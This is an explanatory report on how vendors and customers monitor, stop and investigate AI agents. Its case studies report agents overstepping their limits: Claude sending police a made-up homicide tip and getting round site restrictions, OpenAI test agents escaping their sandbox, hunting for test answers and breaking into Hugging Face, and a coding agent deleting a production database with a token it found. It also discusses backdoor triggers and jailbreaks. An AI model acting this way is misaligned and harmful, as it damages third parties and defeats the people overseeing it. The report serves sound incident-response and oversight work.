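Vendors mainly use two methods. Safety classifiers work during inference, and automated systems or people review stored conversations later.

A classifier can act before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that the company built for its own tests. It looks for a model that is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This stops the model almost immediately, provided that the classifier detects the behaviour.

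Classifiers don't need stored conversations, so they still work under zero data retention. But a request can look harmless by itself. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Similarly, in the bank's case, a classifier might allow each deletion because programmers sometimes have good reason to delete an obsolete test. Forty repositories losing their failing tests in one night would look suspicious to anyone who could see them together.

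Later review can find such patterns, but a search through that much text can also miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it came across a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January.

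Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but no others as severe. Anthropic could go back and look for the case it had missed only because it had stored the transcripts.

If the provider doesn't keep session content, its classifiers still run, but only the customer can review old sessions. If the content never leaves the customer's infrastructure, a classifier works only if someone has installed it there, and its alerts may not reach anyone at the vendor. A customer that holds the model weights can run the model without the classifier.

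Vendors also tend to look for different problems than customers do. Anthropic's new monitoring for businesses looks for serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. A build-repair agent that deletes tests fits neither category. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a closer case, an agent that continues "to act after being told to stop". The bank should still assume it will have to detect the deleted tests itself.

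### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its fetch tool. It also submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

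On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

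Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false homicide tip that its AI had sent to the Philadelphia police website. It found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

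Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also had a record of the message, which they found in the website's tip records after Anthropic called. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective wasted time on it, but nobody asked where it came from either.

This is strong evidence that access to records doesn't guarantee detection. Anthropic ran the test and had no customer privacy to protect. It had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't forbidden submitting forms, so an automated check for broken instructions might have found nothing clearly wrong. A reviewer would have had to notice that Claude claimed to match someone to a description that did not exist.

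The case is weaker evidence about how quickly Anthropic would notice a problem in a customer's agent. Anthropic may monitor customers' traffic differently from internal tests, and a single odd form is harder to spot than an agent that misbehaves all night. Anthropic evidently wasn't satisfied with its monitoring, since it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its measures "reliably catch behaviors like these".

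A faster alert might not have helped, because Claude needed only one action to send the tip. Preventing it would have required a classifier or a rule that blocked the form before Claude submitted it. The bank could similarly set its code host to hold any change that removes a test until a person approves it.

### Retention rules for the strongest models

In most cases, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days so that it can look for patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which include Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies on every platform that offers them. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are exempt, so customers can still use them with zero data retention.

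Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out what customers with zero-retention arrangements have to do on each platform:

| Platform | What the customer has to do | Where the retained data stays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly or on AWS | Turn on retention for the workspace | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Turn on retention in Bedrock | In AWS |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Turn on retention in Google Cloud | In Google Cloud |
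| Microsoft Foundry | Use a separate Azure subscription without zero retention | Not specified |

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The data is deleted after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

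The cloud companies' own pages have described the rule more bluntly. When Fable 5 launched in June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people might review them. With earlier models, this data had stayed inside AWS. Google Cloud also required customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's present wording suggests that the data now stays with the cloud company, but doesn't make clear who can read it there. The bank should ask for the current terms in writing.

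Changing the retention setting can also stop an agent by accident. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock blocks a request if the account has zero retention and the model requires retention. If an administrator set the bank's retention to zero to protect privacy, every agent that used Fable in that region would lose its model.

It is unclear how the 30-day rule works in an AI Factory. Customers there use Claude through Bedrock, and Fable is available in some regions, which suggests that the rule applies. But Amazon promises that model providers have no access to customer content. This wouldn't matter if the bank ran Opus, but if it ran Fable in its own building, it would need to know who stores the prompts and whether Anthropic can monitor them.

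OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded. OpenAI can withdraw this exclusion for a particular customer and model if it gives written notice in advance. The withdrawal can take two forms. In the first, OpenAI keeps the content encrypted on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In the second, which is stricter and meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI staff may read content that a classifier has flagged. These rules apply to OpenAI's own interface, so a customer that gets OpenAI's models through Amazon or Microsoft has to check that company's terms.

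### Confidentiality against vendor oversight

The best argument for letting vendors see what agents do is that a customer sees only its own part of an attack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, and that some of it uses credentials stolen from businesses. A thief with the bank's key could look like an ordinary user to the bank, but the vendor might recognise the same behaviour from another customer's stolen key. Vendor oversight can also protect people who have no contract with anyone involved, such as the Philadelphia police.

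Anthropic's September threat report describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 that involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models (Anthropic, 2026). These cases support monitoring in general better than they support the 30-day rule, which doesn't cover those models. Anthropic justifies the rule by saying that Fable and Mythos could do more damage.

The first argument for confidentiality is that an agent's prompts contain so much information. Vonk describes them as the agent's "entire working memory". The build-repair agent's prompts include source code, error logs and perhaps a password that somebody left in a file. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain information, and those rules may not permit a reviewer at Anthropic to see it. These companies may also have to notify their own customers and amend contracts before another company can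 store the data.

Some customers chose Bedrock because it kept their data away from the model's maker. After the June change, the security research firm Securosis complained that "the broker is now a passthrough". Thieves may also try to steal stored conversations, and governments may demand them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". A customer that already fears a foreign government's power over its vendor has little reason to let that vendor store a month of its agents' work.

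When the bank's own agent makes an ordinary mistake, the case for confidentiality is stronger, because the bank has more complete records than the vendor and knows that it wants to keep its tests. Vendor oversight is more useful when the customer can't or won't act, either because a thief has its credentials or because the customer is responsible for the misuse.

#### Monitoring without handing over the content

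Anthropic's proposed compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data and send any alerts directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic announced the scheme in September 2026 after working with more than 100 companies and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, though Anthropic may withdraw this option.

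A bank's security team would probably be the right people to investigate a stolen key. But if a customer's own managers were using Claude to attack somebody, the alert would go to the company responsible for the attack. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy of the alert. Anthropic could still block individual requests, because its real-time classifiers would continue to apply.

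OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August. The content can stay on infrastructure the customer controls while automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action against the account. This lets OpenAI act against a dishonest customer, but it might also cut off an honest one without being able to see why the alert was false. The customer would then have to decide whether to share the conversations in order to appeal.

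An AI Factory or an air-gapped site could go further by running the classifier locally and sending the vendor only alert counts. The vendor might learn only that the classifier had raised three severe alerts that week. To keep the customer from disabling or altering the classifier, the vendor could include it in the software that the machine must attest before it receives the key to the weights.

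A count of alerts gives the vendor little to act on. Three alerts could mean an attack or a security team testing its own defences, and the vendor would have to ask the customer which it was. A count of zero could mean the classifier doesn't detect the problem, as would probably happen with deleted tests. The report might also arrive late, since on an air-gapped site somebody would have to carry it out of the building.

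## The dispute over whether Anthropic could disable Claude in military networks

In 2026 Anthropic and the US military argued in two federal courts over whether the company could switch off Claude inside the military's networks. The military had declared Anthropic a security risk partly because it might do so. Anthropic replied that it couldn't, and explained in court papers how its models reach military systems and who controls them there. Few vendors have had to describe such an arrangement in this much detail while an opponent looked for mistakes.

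### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the military has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive gave its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law hasn't caught up with AI surveillance.

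On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the military to exclude it from sensitive systems. The Department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It challenged the designation under the 2010 law in a San Francisco district court. Challenges under the 2018 law can go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

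### What the government claimed

The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes much of it. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it felt the military had crossed its "redlines". Government lawyers repeated the claim in March, warning that Anthropic might act "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026).

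Michael also accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". In the memo, this refers to the contract rather than a switch for disabling Claude. Michael argued that by forbidding some lawful uses, Anthropic would gain a say over what the military could do. Such a veto depends on people obeying the contract, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military systems.

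Michael later cited a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. That would have been a serious constraint during an operation, but requiring a phone call is different from being able to disable Claude remotely.

Michael's other example was an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record describe Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department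 that the company had no objection. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use, so the episode is weak evidence that the company could have stopped it.

### Anthropic's answers

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a declaration in March and gave more detail in a later one. Ramasamy had spent six years at AWS, where the work included AI for classified government systems, according to AIChief. Anthropic made the same case to the D.C. Circuit in a 96-page filing on 22 April, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

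AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes Ramasamy as saying that Anthropic has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff can't log in to the Department's systems. These claims are about a model that is already running. They come from an interested party, but the government had a strong incentive to disprove them and didn't. The Department had begun auditing its Anthropic software for signs of intrusion, and it reported no wrongdoing from the audit in court. Its lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

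Anthropic also said that it can't see what the military does with Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores. The monitor also can't block anything, unlike the safeguards in the commercial version. Even if Anthropic had a way to shut Claude off, it would struggle to choose when to do so, because it would have to hear about an operation from a contractor or the news.

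Michael had warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Ramasamy answered that a deployed model doesn't change, and that Anthropic can't patch one like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. This rules out remotely changing Claude's behaviour during an operation, but not a behaviour that Anthropic trained into it earlier. In theory, a vendor could train a model to work normally until a prompt mentioned a particular country and then give bad advice, and the switch wouldn't require any change to the weights.

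Protection against that has to come before installation. Cloud providers and the Department test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of a baseline model and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the Department decides when to install a new version. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the April filing also relied on this chance to test.

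Such tests should catch a model that refuses ordinary military tasks or has become worse overall. They could easily miss a hidden trigger, because a tester would have to happen to enter the prompt that activates it. But the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had planted such a trigger or planned to, or that the existing tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the same concern would apply to any vendor that replaced Anthropic.

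Finally, Anthropic said that it doesn't run the system and that its role ends once it supplies the model to the Department or a prime contractor. AIChief's account of the March declaration describes an air-gapped system managed by a contractor. The people who can switch Claude off therefore don't work for Anthropic.

### What Anthropic could still do

Anthropic decides how to train each new version of Claude, including what the model will refuse to do. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the software might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

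A model can refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record indicates that the agency suspected malice. If Anthropic trained a refusal into a military model, it would affect every use of the kind it covered from the day of installation, and the Department's testers might well notice it. Anthropic couldn't use it to stop one raid that it had just heard about.

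Anthropic could also refuse to supply new versions. The installed model would keep working, but its known faults would remain and rival models would overtake it. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, which let the designation stand while the case continued, noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates. Losing these updates would matter over months but wouldn't affect an immediate operation.

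Ending the contract could take away the military's right to use Claude, but someone with access to the network would still have to turn it off. The district court's order mentions no licence or key that Anthropic has to renew. If the contractor kept running the model, Anthropic would have to complain or go to court.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would help with a smooth move to another provider and keep its models available until the move was complete. Hegseth called the company a security risk but ordered it to continue its services for up to six months. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the D.C. Circuit.

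### What the contractor and the Department could do

A contractor that runs the system could do much of what Anthropic can't, such as shut down the model, block some users or delay a new version. If Anthropic wanted to interfere with a running model, its best chance would be to persuade the contractor to do it, which makes Michael's concern about the conversation with the contractor easier to understand. But a defence contractor would have far more reason to refuse than to help, because it depends on the military for its business and would presumably break its own contract by switching off a system during an operation.

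The government can also stop using Claude without anyone's permission, and several civilian agencies did so within days of Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks. The military had 180 days to stop, probably so it could replace Claude in work that depended on it, since shutting down a model takes much less time.

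| Party | Control over a model running on a military system | Control over the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None directly; it can ask the contractor or the Department to act | Decides how to train it and whether to supply it |
| Contractor or cloud provider | Can stop the model or restrict access on the machines it runs | Cloud providers test it; whoever runs the system can delay it |
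| Department of War | Can block access or order the contractor to stop | Tests it and decides whether and when to install it |

### How the courts ruled

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the law targets covert acts, and that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms isn't an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that this violated the First Amendment.

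The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to Claude once it is in a national security system. The government's case had changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Judge Lin treated the change as one of several signs that the official reasons were a pretext.

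In its April order, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. On 25 September, the court ruled 2–1 for the government.

The 2018 law defines supply chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so a vendor that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks could fit the definition.

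Bot Mutiny reports that, in response to the missing kill switch, the majority judges said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The judges are right that a customer will eventually need a new version and that the vendor decides what goes into it. But this power is much weaker than the one in Michael's memo, because the Department can reject a new version and keep the old one, and training can't affect an operation already under way.

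The courts disagreed about the law far more than about the technology. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the 2018 law to deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could be labeled a national security threat for honestly enforcing its own restrictions. If the ruling stands, the lack of a remote switch won't protect an AI vendor from this label.

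Lin has set aside the designation under the 2010 law, but the one under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

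### Safe from the vendor, and without its help

This case is somewhat reassuring for customers that fear sabotage by their vendors. Nayara Energy lost its email because Microsoft hosted the service and could suspend it. If Anthropic had objected to a military operation, it could have protested, sued or withheld its next model, but Claude would have kept working in the meantime. The remaining risk is in the next version. The military can reduce that risk by keeping the old version ready while it tests the new one, and by having another vendor's model approved as a replacement.

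But suppose the build-repair agent worked on a military network and began deleting tests from the software that schedules ammunition deliveries. Anthropic wouldn't see it happening and couldn't stop it. Claude Gov's monitor probably wouldn't give the prompts a high risk score, because deleting a test looks so ordinary, and it couldn't block the agent even if it did. Whoever was on duty at the contractor or the Department would have to notice the problem and shut the agent down.

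Anthropic might discover the fault first, in its own tests or at another customer, and could then tell the Department what to look for. But it couldn't find out which copies were misbehaving or confirm that anyone had stopped them. A corrected model would have to be trained, tested by the cloud providers and the Department, approved, and installed. Until then, the faulty one would keep running unless people inside the network turned it off.

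The Department could ask Anthropic to build a remote stop for such emergencies, but that would give Anthropic the power Michael accused it of having. The military would be safer keeping control of the shutdown and giving its staff what the bank's night engineer needs: logs of the agent's actions, the authority to stop it without waiting for a senior officer, and practice in doing so.

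## Who does what when an agent causes an incident

Halting the agent is one part of responding to an incident. Somebody first has to detect the problem and judge its severity, which security teams call triage. Containment, which usually includes halting the agent, keeps the damage from spreading. After that, people have to preserve evidence, repair the damage and its cause, decide whether to restart the agent, and notify everyone affected. The bank's engineer can do some of this alone, but the vendor and the cloud company hold records and controls that the engineer can't access.

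### How vendors divide the responsibility

For self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic secures the sessions, the work queue and the separation between customers, and leaves the inside of the sandbox to the customer. Anthropic says it can't tell when a worker's key has leaked, verify how the customer built the worker, isolate one tool from another inside the sandbox, or enforce rules on how long the customer keeps session data.

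The list covers prevention but doesn't set out how quickly Anthropic will answer an urgent call, who investigates, or who decides when an agent may run again. The bank should get those answers in writing before an incident.

AWS divides responsibility for its whole cloud in a similar way. It handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware and software beneath its services, and customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers their data, their settings and who has access. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. A company that buys a finished assistant from Microsoft is mainly responsible for how people use it, while one that builds its own agent on rented machines is responsible for much more.

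These divisions work best against intruders. The bank gave the build-repair agent a token and permission to change code, so the agent isn't an intruder. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. A security team that responds only to unauthorised access might leave the deleted tests to the developers, who may not know how to preserve evidence or revoke a token.

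The table gives a workable division of responsibilities for the bank, assuming Anthropic runs the harness and the bank rents its sandbox machines from a cloud company.

| Stage | Customer | Vendor | Infrastructure operator | What one has to ask another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compares the agent's log with changes in its repositories | Looks for serious misuse and unusual use of keys | Watches its machines and network | Vendor or operator asks the customer whether odd activity was intended |
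| Triage | Decides whether it wanted the agent to do this | Checks whether other customers have the same fault | Identifies the account and machine involved | Customer asks the vendor whether it knows of the fault |
| Containment | Stops the sandbox and revokes its own tokens | Stops the session or inference | Suspends machines or blocks their traffic | Customer asks for help with any part it can't reach |
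| Evidence | Copies the sandbox's disk and logs | Keeps the session history | Keeps access and network logs | Customer asks both to keep records that they would otherwise delete |
| Repair | Restores the tests and changes the instructions | Fixes the harness or model | Restores lost data from its own backups | Customer asks what is recoverable, and how soon |
| Restart | Approves its own agent | Lifts any block it imposed | Lifts any block it imposed | Customer asks for evidence that the fix works |
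| Notification | Tells its clients and regulators | Tells other customers and regulators | Tells customers whose data or machines the agent reached | Each asks the others for facts it can't see |

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), PocketOS's coding agent deleted the live production database that those firms relied on. PocketOS was the customer, Cursor was the agent's vendor, Anthropic had made the model inside it, and the cloud company Railway was the infrastructure operator.

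Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request. The database and the backups stored on the same volume were gone nine seconds later.

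Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, in a public post. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

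Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, explains that customers who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

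The two accounts disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make it obvious which to choose.

Nobody could realistically have stopped this agent in time, because a stop command sent to a worker that checks in every 30 seconds would have arrived after the deletion. Cursor and Anthropic had no copy of the data, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. Only Railway could restore the data, and for three days its customer didn't know whether it would. A Swedish TV production may have been less lucky. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* described an agent's deletion that lost "hundreds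 of days" of production work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its own models on its own machines, so it was the vendor, the customer and the infrastructure operator. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. Without any person telling them to, the agents got out of the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, looked for the answers to the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

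The timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop. |
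| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service. It takes the service offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
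| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents take their last recorded action there, after Hugging Face's security team cuts off network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who ran the agents. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity involving internal accounts. |
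| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

Hugging Face removed the agents from its network about four and a half days after their first recorded action. They kept running at OpenAI, which let the tests continue for another six days because it hadn't realised what was happening. Meanwhile, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. Even after the alert on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed before the first stop. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account.

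Hugging Face couldn't ask OpenAI to stop the agents because it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI made the connection after it searched files the agents had left on another company's service and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The bank's engineer at least knows which agent is running and which firms to call, but an outsider whose website the agent damaged might not.

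### Deciding before the facts are clear

OpenAI had enough information to act much sooner. It began stopping the tests 22 days after the alert that its on-call staff judged harmless, and almost eight weeks after a team first saw the agents communicating. The people who led the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". As with the false tip to Philadelphia police, the records existed but the right people hadn't connected them.

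OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so it may not give as much warning of a different kind of failure. A page on 10 July would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, which the staff on 27 June did not do.

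Thirty minutes is too long for some agents. How long to wait should depend on what a pause costs. Suppose pausing the build-repair agent costs the bank £100 an hour in delayed work, and a real fault does £10,000 of damage an hour. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 1% (100 ÷ 10,000). Pausing an agent that screens payments for fraud might cost £5,000 an hour. If a fault did the same damage, pausing that agent would be worthwhile only when the chance of a real fault was above 50%.

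The bank can't estimate these numbers well at two in the morning. It could instead decide in advance which agents the engineer should pause on suspicion and which the engineer should pause only with a manager's approval. The build-repair agent belongs in the first group.

### Stopping one agent or all of them

If the fault comes from one agent's instructions, the bank needs to stop only that agent. If it comes from the model or the harness, every agent that uses that model or harness may have the fault. The engineer usually can't tell at first which of these is the source. Stopping all forty of the bank's agents would contain the problem but also interrupt payments and customer service.

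A reasonable compromise is to stop the misbehaving agent completely and restrict the others that share its model or harness to reading and reporting. The engineer should also ask Anthropic whether other customers have reported the same behaviour. If they have, the fault is probably not in the bank's instructions, and the bank should stop more of its agents.

The vendor faces the same choice on a larger scale. Anthropic could withdraw a faulty model from all the customers it serves directly, including thousands whose agents are working normally. It can't see what most of those agents are used for, so it can't know which ones would cause harm if they stopped suddenly.

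A company can also have trouble finding every copy of an agent. OpenAI stopped the tests that were running on 19 July and blocked new ones on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload using the same family of internal models, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task. The bank could do something similar by keeping a list of its agents with the model, harness, owner and credentials of each.

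### Preserving evidence or killing at once

Killing a container stops the agent but also erases the container's memory and often its disk. Red Hat, a software company, tested Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes in a set-up that destroys each sandbox when its session ends. An engineer who kills the sandbox before investigating may have only the session log at Anthropic and the changes in the repositories to examine.

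Most container software lets the engineer freeze a container before killing it, which suspends every process but leaves the memory and disk intact. The engineer should then stop the session at Anthropic, because another worker may claim it when the frozen one misses its heartbeats. After that, the engineer should revoke the tokens, copy the disk and memory, and only then kill the container. If the engineer has never frozen a container before, it is better to kill it straight away, because the agent will keep working through repositories while the engineer learns how.

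The bank also has to preserve evidence outside the sandbox. It should archive the session at Anthropic rather than delete it, because deletion removes the history. It should ask its model provider and cloud company to keep any logs due for deletion, which may be only 30 days away.

Anthropic warns that the agent's commands can alter the local copy of a memory store, where the agent keeps its notes, even if the customer has marked the store as read-only. The agent would then work from the altered notes while the original at Anthropic stayed the same. If the engineer copied only the original, they might be unable to explain a strange decision by the agent.

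Better records make the investigation faster. Red Hat used OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that identifies which program inside it tried to open each connection, whereas ordinary containers show only which container the attempt came from. OpenShell could let the bank tell the agent's attempts from those of a script the agent had left running.

#### The agent's own explanation

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent replied with what Crane calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken and admitting that it had guessed. The reply is useful evidence of the agent's instructions, since Crane found that the rules it quoted were consistent with Cursor's published ones. It is much weaker evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. Investigators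 should rely on the recorded commands and on any reasoning the model wrote before it acted.

#### When the vendor's model won't help

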